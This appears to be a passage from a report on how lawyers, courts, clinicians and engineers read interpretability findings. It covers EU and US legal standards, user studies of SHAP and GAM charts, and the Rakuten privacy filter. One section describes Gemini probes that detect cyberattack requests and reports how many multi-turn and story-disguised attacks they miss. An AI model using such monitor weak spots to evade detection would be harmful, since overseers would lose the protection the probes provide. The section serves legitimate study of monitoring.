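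The CJEU ruled that a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. It must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that an Austrian provision was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access when this would compromise a trade secret. The judgment does not discuss interpretability, but a similar procedure could let an expert examine a model's activations in confidence and check a plain account for the applicant.

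The right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the CJEU ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding how to act. By analogy, a clinic that always follows a tool's score might fall under the rule, while one whose doctors regularly overrule it probably would not.

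### Three explanations of the same refusal

The CJEU suggested that, in a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. An invented scorecard shows how this counterfactual statement compares with a SHAP chart.

Every applicant starts with 500 points. Having no missed payments adds 60, and so does living at the same address for at least three years. The company accepts anyone with 550 or more. An applicant who has missed a payment and recently moved has 500 points, so the company refuses her.

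Suppose that 80% of applicants have no missed payments and 50% have lived at their address for three years. SHAP compares this applicant's points with the average for each factor:

$$\text{payments: } 0 - 0.8 \times 60 = -48 \qquad \text{address: } 0 - 0.5 \times 60 = -30$$

Both numbers are correct but easy to misread. Three years at the address would have earned her 60 points and brought her score to 560. That change, or having no missed payment, would have been enough on its own to change the outcome. Her lawyer might instead add back the 30 points for the address, get 530, and wrongly conclude that the recent move made no difference. The chart ranks the missed payment first only because missed payments are less common than recent moves among the other applicants.

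A counterfactual statement avoids this problem: "We would have accepted you if you had lived at your address for three years." If the company has recorded the wrong moving date, she can see what to contest. For a scorecard, an expert can also check the statement by changing one entry and recalculating the score, without studying the model's internals.

The weakness of a counterfactual explanation is that the company chooses which counterfactual to give. Suppose it tells an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had lived at a different address. It could have said just as truthfully that it would have accepted her if she had not missed a payment. If changing her sex would also have reversed the refusal, the statement about her address would still be true but would leave out the fact her lawyer most needs. The lawyer should therefore ask for the effect of every type of data the system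 used, or for a chance to try other changes.

Now suppose the company replaces the scorecard with a neural network and reports that feature 812, labelled "unstable housing", was active at 0.31. This falls far short of what the CJEU requires, because the applicant cannot tell which of her data activated the feature (an address in a student district might have been enough), whether the label is right, or whether the feature affected her score.

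| Form | Which data the system used | How the data led to the result | What the applicant can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Shown, if the chart includes every input | Only by comparison with other applicants | Wrong entries, though the size of each effect is easy to misread |
| Counterfactual statement | Only the data it mentions | Clear for the change it describes | The entry it mentions |
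| List of active features | Not shown | Not shown without a causal test | Very little |

A counterfactual statement with a full list of the data used is probably the best default of these forms. The list is needed because a single statement omits most of the data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty as letting people understand which data the system used and how. The press release is not binding, but its summary fits the judgment's requirement to explain the procedure. The evidence on how readers respond to these forms is indirect, because the experiments described earlier mostly tested clinicians with SHAP charts rather than lawyers with features or probes.

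Findings about a model's internals could still reveal what the other two forms miss. The GDPR restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. If a model inferred ethnic origin from an applicant's postcode, a SHAP chart or a counterfactual would show only the postcode. Detecting the inference would take a probe and a causal test, as with the hospital tools that had race removed from their data. The judgment does not address whether such a decision would legally be "based on" sensitive data.

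The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions ask the organisation for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a person made the final decision. The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026, so a lawyer who wants to rely on either article should first check the current official text for the date it applies.

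### Expert evidence in American courts

In the United States, a lawyer would normally present an interpretability finding in court through an expert witness. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs that testimony. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

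Judges often assess reliability using the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. These factors are guidelines, so a method can fail one and still be admissible. Some state courts use the older *Frye* test, which depends on general acceptance alone.

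Suppose a job applicant sues an employer, claiming that its screening model rejected her because of her ethnic origin. Her expert reports that a feature labelled "immigrant background" was active when the model processed her CV, and that a probe can predict ethnic origin from the model's activations with an AUROC of 0.95.

| Factor | Feature label | Probe result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Possible, by predicting from the label which new CVs activate the feature | Possible, on CVs the probe has not seen |
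| Error rate | Unknown unless the expert has tested this label | Measurable at a chosen threshold, for people like those in the test data |
| Peer review | May cover the method, but rarely this feature | May cover the method, but rarely this probe |
| Standards | No agreed format | No agreed format |
| General acceptance | Strongest as a starting point for further tests | Strongest for the claim that the information is readable |

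The probe does better, mainly because the expert can measure its errors, but a judge could easily mistake an AUROC of 0.95 for an error rate of 5%. An average score across thousands of feature labels would be a poor substitute for a test of the label in dispute.

The expert also has to defend the use of any language model that wrote the feature label or labelled the probe's training data. The opposing lawyer can ask about that model's errors as well as the probe's, and cite published findings that conflict with the expert's.

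Under the *Frye* test, general acceptance depends on which community the judge considers relevant. Papers from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which advises the federal judiciary, discuss two state cases, *Puloka* and *Weber*, in which courts applied the test to AI-generated evidence. In *Puloka*, a Washington judge excluded an AI-enhanced video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. In the hiring case, the employer could argue that the relevant community is the whole machine learning field, which may be less likely to accept sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as evidence than the researchers who build them.

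Even an excellent probe supports only the claim that the model represents the applicant's ethnic origin, but she has to prove that the model rejected her because of her ethnic origin. An expert who told the jury that the model "knew" it would be inviting them to assume that the model rejected her because of it. A judge could exclude the testimony for that reason, or admit it only as evidence that the information was available to the model.

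A simpler experiment would help her more. The expert could change only the name on her CV, run both versions through the model many times, and report how often it rejected each. This would be much easier to defend because the method is familiar and the result concerns her own application. But it might miss the problem if the model inferred her origin from many details, such as her school, languages and volunteer work, because the expert could not change all of those without changing her qualifications. Removing information about her origin from the activations could then be worth the extra difficulty, if the expert used retrained probes and random controls, as Jiang did.

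### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. A police officer might run a facial recognition program and testify about the match without knowing how the program works. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

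If a technician prints a model's prediction with a written explanation, the jury may treat the explanation as expert opinion, even though no expert has checked it against the model.

The Advisory Committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The original draft would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether courts needed a rule yet.

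In testimony published by the U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case up to January 2026 in which a party had tried to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts may be right, because the witness's finding covers only generative AI, which excludes facial recognition, and searches of case law miss evidence unless a dispute over it appears in a written decision.

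In May, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), set out a revised draft rule in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests.

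The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works

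A good probe report would help with several of these, and a feature page with very few. Under the note, if nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert describes how developers trained the system and validation studies show a low error rate. A party with strong validation results might therefore not need to explain the model's internals under this draft.

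That position is reasonable, since a jury deciding whether to believe a facial match gets more help from the program's error rate than from a list of its active features. Judge Richard Sullivan, a committee member, said in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* that a machine may be reliable even if no witness can explain how it learns, but that courts cannot then apply the traditional *Daubert* analysis to it. An error rate measures average accuracy, so it is less useful when the dispute is about why a system treated one person as it did, as with the rejected job applicant.

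Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided against a new round of public comment and planned to consult technical experts instead. It kept a revised draft under study, so the statement in Bellin's abstract that the proposal did not survive public comment is true only of the original draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at an October 15 committee meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

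### Two English decisions

English judges can also admit expert evidence and then give it little or no weight. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI Use* (2026) describes two recent examples.

In *Abbott v MOD*, the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool's output, because it was not possible to understand how the tool had obtained its results or to interrogate its workings. Interpretability research that produced a causal test the other side could repeat would have come closer to letting them interrogate the tool than a list of labelled features, because someone would still have had to explain how the list was produced. One law firm notes that the court did not analyse the point in detail, so the decision is weak guidance on how much explanation would have been enough.

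In *Cornwall Council v M and F*, a child care case, an independent social worker had Microsoft Copilot generate an entire report from her notes. She said the opinions were her own, but two of her reports still contained Copilot's comments on its drafting. One comment described a version as shorter and more likely to withstand cross-examination. The Family Court placed no significant weight on her evidence, partly because of the AI authorship and partly because it lacked rigour and clarity.

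If a language model writes an expert's explanation of interpretability findings, a lawyer will ask which sentences come from the experiment and which from the language model, and the expert has to be able to answer for each one. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has recommended that experts declare any use of AI that generates or influences the substance of a report. Feature labels written by a language model would probably count as such use.

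### Explanations built from precedents

Lawyers normally justify a conclusion by comparing the case with earlier ones. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) argues that models' predictions of court decisions should be explained in the same way. Lawyers would need no new training to read an explanation that lists earlier cases. Most existing methods instead highlight words, sentences or paragraphs in the facts of a case. The paper objects that no accepted legal theory describes how individual words or sentences affect an outcome.

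For a prediction model, the only possible precedents are the cases in its training data. Valvoda and Cotterell wanted to know which of these affected a given prediction. The direct method would be to remove one case, retrain the model, and measure the change, but they had more than 8,000 training cases. They used influence functions instead, which estimate the effect of giving one training case slightly more weight:

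$$\iota(z, z') = -\nabla \ell_{z'}(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_z(\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a training case, $z'$ is the new case, and $\theta$ are the trained model's parameters. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts a case, and its gradient $\nabla \ell$ shows how changing the parameters would change that loss. $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained model. The result estimates how much the training case would change the loss on the new one. It links a prediction to the training data rather than identifying what the activations represent, as a feature or a probe does.

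Valvoda and Cotterell used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. From the facts of a case, their models predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court had found that a state breached. The researchers then sorted earlier cases by how they related to the new one. An applied precedent has the same outcome as the new case, and a distinguished precedent has a different one. A precedent is positive if the court found a breach and negative if it found none.

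The study's narrow definition of precedent includes only the cases that the judges cited. Its broad definition includes every earlier case in which the applicant had claimed a breach of the same articles. The table shows the Spearman correlation between one model's influence scores and each kind of precedent, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Kind of precedent | Cited by the judges | Same articles claimed |
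|---|---|---|
| Applied, positive | 0.013 | 0.180 |
| Applied, negative | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Distinguished, positive | −0.003 | −0.026 |
| Distinguished, negative | −0.002 | −0.023 |

The highest correlation for any of the four models was 0.180, which is weak. It comes from the broad definition, which includes many cases that the judges never mentioned. It may not reflect legal reasoning at all, because a model that learns to predict breaches will naturally be influenced most by training cases with breaches of the same articles, whatever the facts.

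The correlations with cited cases are not directly comparable with the others, because judges cited only 2,012 positive applied precedents, while the broad definition produced 643,377. By a rough calculation, even a model that ranked every cited case first would have a correlation of no more than about 0.1. The observed correlation of 0.013 is therefore less negligible than it looks, though still far below that maximum.

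Models that predicted outcomes better did not necessarily use precedent more as judges do. The model with the best F1, at 0.68, had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the one with the worst, at 0.64, had 0.137. Valvoda and Cotterell also checked whether the models relied on precedents that supported their own predictions, right or wrong. These overall correlations were even lower, between 0.007 and 0.032. A lawyer given the most influential cases as an explanation would often find that they did not support the predicted outcome.

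These were small models built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and a related model trained on legal text, so current systems may do better or worse. The human rights court is also an imperfect test because its earlier decisions do not formally bind it, although it usually follows them. The researchers compared the models with written judgments but did not ask lawyers to use the explanations.

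The study still shows the danger of choosing a form of explanation because a profession finds it familiar. A lawyer who sees *Smith v. Jones* listed beside a prediction will probably assume that the model applied the reasoning in that case, but an influence score shows only that training on the case pushed the prediction one way or the other. The assumption is just as unsafe when a chatbot cites a case, because the chatbot may have reached its answer before finding the citation.

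Valvoda and Cotterell suggest models that first retrieve precedents and then base their prediction on them, much as a judge would. A lawyer could at least test such a system by removing a retrieved precedent and checking whether the prediction changes.

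## What engineers do with a finding

Engineers can test a finding by changing the system and running it again, but they first have to understand the finding, which a technical education doesn't guarantee.

Software and machine-learning engineers build products on a model, so they choose it, monitor it and fix its failures. Engineers in other fields use a model as one part of a larger system, such as a robot or the controller of a chemical plant.

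### What technical training leaves out

A control engineer may be good at statistics and programming and still find interpretability papers hard to read. *Mechanistic interpretability for non-NLP people, a primer*, a blog post for such readers, attributes this to vocabulary that assumes years of reading about language models. It also warns readers who know SHAP that this research, unlike SHAP, tries to find out what the network computed on the way to its output.

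The word "feature" can confuse engineers as easily as clinicians. If a network predicts pump failures from sensor readings, a "temperature feature" may be a pattern of activations that responds to rising temperature, not the temperature sensor. Its label is also harder to check, because sensor data is harder to interpret at a glance than a medical passage. According to the primer, even defining the features is harder with continuous readings, which have no tokens.

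Machine-learning engineers are more familiar with the subject than clinicians and lawyers, but they have similar trouble using findings. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) describes 18 practitioners at a large technology company who worked with text and had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability, even though their tasks varied. Orgad and colleagues write that using interpretability methods takes a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised libraries. They also think that many results, such as a report that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", are too vague for debugging.

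The experiments below tested data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners, using SHAP and a simpler kind of model. Their results apply only by analogy to features and probes, and even less directly to a pump engineer.

### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied whether data scientists could use two popular tools to find faults in a model and its data. One tool was SHAP. The other builds a generalised additive model (GAM), which calculates its prediction as a sum:

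$$\text{score}(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Each $f$ depends on a single input, so a chart can show exactly what the model does with that input. SHAP is for models too complex to chart this way.

The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built these problems into a task with 1994 US census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which caused a spike at 38 in the charts. Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model with one of the tools and answered questions about each problem.

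| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, as two inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

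The scoring generously counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. An experienced data scientist could also raise the two problems that most people noticed without studying a chart. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

A survey of 197 data scientists used the same data and tools. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Only about a third of all respondents gave a neutral or low rating for readiness.

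Although every participant had a tutorial, at most 5.6% could accurately explain what the numbers on the score axis meant for any type of chart, and about half did not understand the axis at all. People using the GAM read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people using SHAP read theirs.

More experienced participants read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17), accounting for about 3% of the variation.

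Kaur and colleagues conclude that people trusted the tools too much because the tools had visualisations and were publicly available. The participants' comments support this, but everyone in the study saw charts, so it could not measure how much the charts increased confidence. Among the eleven, average trust in the tools rose only slightly, from 3.7 before the task to 3.9 after it.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added the missing comparison. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and gave them the census data with two of the same faults. The control group had no ready-made explanations and had to write code for any it wanted. The other four groups had static charts from a GAM, static charts from SHAP, an interactive dashboard from Microsoft, or an interactive dashboard from Google.

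People with static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers had expected the interactive dashboards to make people think more carefully, but accuracy did not improve, and participants found that the dashboards took more effort and were less usable.

They attribute this to "satisficing", which means settling for the first answer that seems good enough. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and lowering the fare to $10 reverses that prediction. Raising the age to 70 does not, because first-class passengers were likely to survive anyway. But many people, if asked which change would reverse the prediction, would find the higher age plausible.

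Dropout may explain part of the accuracy gap. The control group had the hardest task, and the researchers gave it hints so that fewer people would give up. If more people gave up in that group anyway, those who stayed may have been unusually persistent. Still, the experiment is the best evidence here that a ready-made explanation can leave a technical reader understanding less.

More training may lead people to make different mistakes rather than fewer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on the Titanic data. Novices treated SHAP's charts as the truth about the data. Experts started from their own hypotheses, skimmed the charts and often dismissed them. Several experts blamed SHAP for odd results that came from the data or the model, and only two recognised that SHAP was revealing a real fault.

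Novices answered 80.9% of the final questions correctly and experts 74.2%. The difference is less than one question in ten, and with so few participants it could easily be chance. All the participants were 30 or under, so none of the experts had decades of practice.

### Alerts, tests, controls and dashboards

Engineers often receive a finding as part of a tool rather than as a paper. The record they need depends on the tool, but it should always name the model version.

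| Form | What the engineer gets | What the record should contain | What retraining the model can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A flag when a probe's score passes a threshold | The threshold and the reason for it, errors by type of input, cost | The scores may no longer mean the same thing |
| Regression test | A pass or fail after each update | The test cases, the number of runs, the size of change that counts as a failure | A test that reads activations needs rebuilding |
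| Steering control | A setting that strengthens or weakens a feature | Side effects, a comparison with a prompt, who maintains the tool | The feature and its setting may no longer apply |
| Dashboard | Charts of features or scores | The meaning and units of every number | The charts may still describe the old model |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how much information an alert can hide. Google DeepMind built the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose the threshold $\tau$ that minimised a weighted average of the errors on several sets of prompts:

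$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on one set and $w_i$ is its weight. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights suit a service where nearly all requests are innocent. The threshold depends on Google's priorities, so it may not suit another company's internal tool, where a missed attack might matter more than a false alarm.

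A weighted average error can also be low even when some of the errors in it are large. The probe the team selected for further tests had a weighted error of 2.64%, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as a story. An engineer needs those separate figures to decide what else to install.

One standard type of probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% in very long ones, a failure that would be hard to notice in use. Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem but cost 22 times as much, so the team also developed probes that combine the scores of individual tokens differently. The documentation for an alert should therefore state the longest input its makers tested.

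A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already produces. The selected probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every prompt. Error was lowest when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars were wide. Such a system has two thresholds and two models, and updating either model can change its results.

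Retraining a model can make a probe useless without causing an error. The probe's weights refer to particular activations, and after retraining the same information may be in different ones. The probe will still produce scores, but they may mean little. Retraining the probe also introduces some variation, because the results depend on its random starting point. The Gemini team trained each type of probe from 100 starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

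Features have the same problem, since a feature page applies to only one sparse autoencoder (SAE). Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes a separate SAE for each model.

Where possible, engineers should turn a finding into a regression test of the model's outputs. Suppose a causal test shows that a hospital's readmission model relies on postcodes, and the developer fixes it. The team could keep 500 pairs of records that differ only in postcode and run them after every update. If the average risk score differed between the two halves of the pairs by more than an agreed amount, the update would fail. This test would work on any later model, whereas one that measured a "postcode direction" in the activations would need rebuilding for each new model.

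Steering controls depend on their supplier as well as on the model. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announced an interface for adjusting the features of Llama 3 8B. Goodfire has since deprecated the interface and the API that let other software use it, according to a February 2026 notice. An engineer who had built a product on them would have to find a replacement. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did, so an engineer should try a prompt first.

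The charting experiments apply most directly to dashboards. *Gamut*, an earlier study of an interactive dashboard, found that data scientists adapt explanations to their audience and must balance simplicity against completeness. Cutting the definition of the score to simplify an explanation is a poor choice, because most people in the 2020 survey could not define the score themselves.

### From SAE features to a privacy filter

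Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the two companies built a filter to do this. The results it reports are the companies' own claims.

The filter had to handle English and Japanese and miss very little. The team could not train it on real messages because of customers' privacy, so they used synthetic ones. The team worked in four steps.

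1. It trained an SAE with 32,768 features on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.
2. It trained probes on the synthetic messages to classify each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Some probes read the raw activations and others read the SAE features.
3. It tested the probes on synthetic messages and on real ones from Rakuten.
4. Rakuten deployed the probe that read SAE features.

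The SAE probe performed best because it generalized better from synthetic to real messages. Goodfire's researchers write that this surprised them, since earlier studies had mostly found no advantage for SAE features. They suggest that the cause may be the large difference between the training data and the real messages, or the Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The SAE probe did not do better on English alone. Notes for a podcast with two Goodfire employees, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, also list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. Other companies should therefore test both on their own data.

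The comparison with ordinary methods is less favourable to the SAE probe. The team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, for the same task. DeBERTa found as many items as the probe when matches needed exact boundaries, and more when covering half of an item was enough. Neither measure quite fits a privacy officer's needs, because a filter that hides a whole address plus the next comma fails the strict test, while one that leaves half the address visible passes the lenient one.

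Goodfire reports that its probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, at comparable accuracy. On its page for customers, Goodfire gives the range as 15 to 500 times. Both sets of figures compare the probe with large general-purpose models, so they don't show that it was cheaper than DeBERTa.

Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice. It argues that a company can add more probes at almost no extra cost and without affecting the existing ones, whereas a fine-tuned model needs further training for each new task. This is a good reason to use probes if Rakuten expects to need many filters, but the published results cover only one.

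The filter runs on a "sidecar", a separate copy of Llama that reads each message alongside the model that answers the customer. This setup lets Rakuten replace its main model without retraining the probe, but it also means the probe provides no information about what the main model represents.

The filter works without anyone reading a feature label. Goodfire writes that the features the probe relies on are "very interpretable" but does not publish the analysis behind this claim. The filter is good evidence that an interpretability tool can be useful in a product, but it does not show that an engineer learned something about a model and changed the product because of it. The post also reports no results from after deployment, such as how much personal data the filter has missed.

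### Judging a finding by what it enables

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions outside interpretability research, meaning decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They rate the work on two scales: how precisely it describes the action, and how well its authors have tested whether the action helps.

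For a finding meant to change a model, they recommend these checks:

- It works better than ordinary methods such as prompting or fine-tuning.
- Changing the components it identifies has the predicted effect.
- The result holds for other models, data and random starting points.
- Unrelated behaviour stays the same.

The main test of an explanation meant to help a user is whether people do the task better with it. The explanation should also be understandable and stay stable when the input changes slightly.

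Rakuten's filter does well on precision, because the post describes exactly what the companies built, and on testing, because they used real messages. It does not clearly pass the comparison with ordinary methods. It also may not have led to a new decision, since Rakuten could have filtered the same data with DeBERTa.

Testing a finding matters more than acting on it. Most data scientists in the 2020 survey were ready to deploy a model even when they had seen nonsensical charts. If researchers were rewarded whenever readers acted on a finding, those charts would have counted as a success.

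A useful product is also weak evidence that a finding is true. Orgad and colleagues expect practical applications to help show that insights reflect the model's real behaviour. But Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in an online exchange that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better. If so, neither a disappointing probe nor Rakuten's good result shows whether the features are right, and a causal test is still necessary.

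Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative and do not want every paper to lead to a product. They cite a 2021 study that described some of a model's layers as a memory of keys and values. The study recommended no specific action, but later researchers used the idea to develop ways of editing what a model has stored. They also cite the computer scientist David Bau, who argues for research driven by curiosity because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. That is a good argument for funding and publishing such work, but engineers still need to know when a finding is at this early stage.

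If researchers accept the argument, a write-up for engineers should begin with the decision it supports and put the simplest alternative beside the result. For the imaginary probe that detects dosing errors in discharge summaries, it might read:

> Version 3 of the probe flags summaries from version 41 of the summary model that score above 0.62, so that they can be sent to a pharmacist. On 4,000 summaries from two wards, it missed 14% of errors and flagged 2% of correct summaries. A fine-tuned classifier missed 12% of errors and also flagged 2% of correct summaries. The probe has not been tested on summaries longer than three pages, and it needs to be retrained and retested after any model update.

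An engineer could reasonably choose the classifier after reading this, unless the hospital planned to add more probes. A write-up of an exploratory finding could open with "Use: none yet" and then describe the experiment that would have to succeed before anyone relied on the finding.

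## Misreadings caused by unequal knowledge, and ways to catch them

An engineer might rerun an interpretability experiment to check it, but most clinicians and lawyers cannot. The researchers who ran the experiment usually cannot check the medicine or law in it.

Suppose a team builds a probe for hearsay in American trial transcripts. A language model labels the training data by marking every passage in which a witness repeats what somebody else said, and the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on new transcripts. A trial lawyer would know that a repeated statement is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove what it asserts. The probe therefore detects reported speech, whether or not it is hearsay. But the lawyer sees the AUROC without the labelling instructions, the researchers notice nothing wrong with those instructions, and each side may assume that the other has checked.

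Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, write that developers tend to design explanations as if the users were people like themselves. They cite fieldwork in which business analysts read a model's accuracy score as a judgment of its overall performance, while data scientists saw information about types of error in the same score.

### Words with two meanings

Clinicians may take "feature" to mean an input variable, but a feature label such as "deception" can cause more trouble. If a feature with that label is active while a model processes a witness statement, a lawyer may conclude that the model has detected a lie or is about to mislead its user. The feature may respond only to the topic of deception, in which case it would be just as active on an accurate news report about a fraud trial. To find out, researchers can test it on true texts about lying and on false statements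 that never mention lying.

Researchers may also write that a model "knows" something when they mean that they can read it from the activations with a probe. In a lawsuit, what someone knew about a danger can decide whether they are liable, so a lawyer will take the word to mean far more.

Researchers misread the experts' words too. In a clinical note, "patient denies alcohol use" normally means only that the patient said they don't drink. A researcher who found a feature active on such sentences could easily label it "dishonesty", and a nurse would quickly correct the label. Contract lawyers use "consideration" to mean what each party gives in exchange, not thoughtfulness.

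### Causes in the model and causes in the patient

A probe alone does not show that a model uses the information the probe detects, but a diagram can make readers forget this. Researchers often draw a circuit, a small part of a network that they believe performs a task, as boxes joined by arrows. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the parts of a circuit affect one another, but that their link to the task is only a correlation until someone tests it by intervening. A reader cannot tell from the arrows which of these relationships the researchers tested.

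Even a successful causal test of a model can mislead hospital staff. A model that predicts which patients will die in hospital might have a feature that responds to palliative care consultations. If researchers suppress the feature and the predicted risk falls, they have shown that the model uses it. Doctors request these consultations for patients who are already very ill, but a manager who reads that "palliative care consultations drive predicted mortality" might conclude that the consultations harm patients. The experiment only tested what changes the model's prediction, so it provides no evidence about whether consultations affect patients' survival.

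### Faith in numbers

Ehsan and colleagues tested how a background in AI changes people's reactions to explanations. They compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. All were 25 or younger.

The participants watched videos of three robots trying to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves, with the same successes and failures, and differed only in the explanation on the screen:

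- reasons for each move in plain English
- a bare statement of the move, such as "I will move right"
- a set of unlabelled numbers

The numbers were Q-values, the software's estimates of how useful each possible move would be. The software picks the move with the highest value. The numbers do not show why one move scores higher than another, and the researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which move each one belonged to.

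Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities. The table shows which of the two less informative explanations each group preferred.

| Quality | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Bare statements | Bare statements |
| Inspires confidence | No clear difference | Bare statements |
| Intelligent | Numbers | No clear difference |
| Friendly | Bare statements | Bare statements |
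| Deserves a second chance | No clear difference | Bare statements |

The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the bare statements, yet they rated the robot that displayed numbers as more intelligent. Many wrote that numbers were a sign of an algorithm at work, although the same algorithm controlled all three robots. They also expected to be able to use the numbers to debug the robot, even though they could not interpret them. Some people without an AI background were impressed because the numbers made no sense to them. One wrote that because they "could not understand" the output, they "deemed it to be intelligent".

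Technical training evidently does not protect people from this mistake, just as it did not stop data scientists from approving models after seeing nonsensical charts. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls the habit of associating numbers with intelligence the "numeric heuristic" and advises designers not to encourage it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which describes the same experiment, warns that a dishonest developer could exploit this habit by displaying manipulated numbers.

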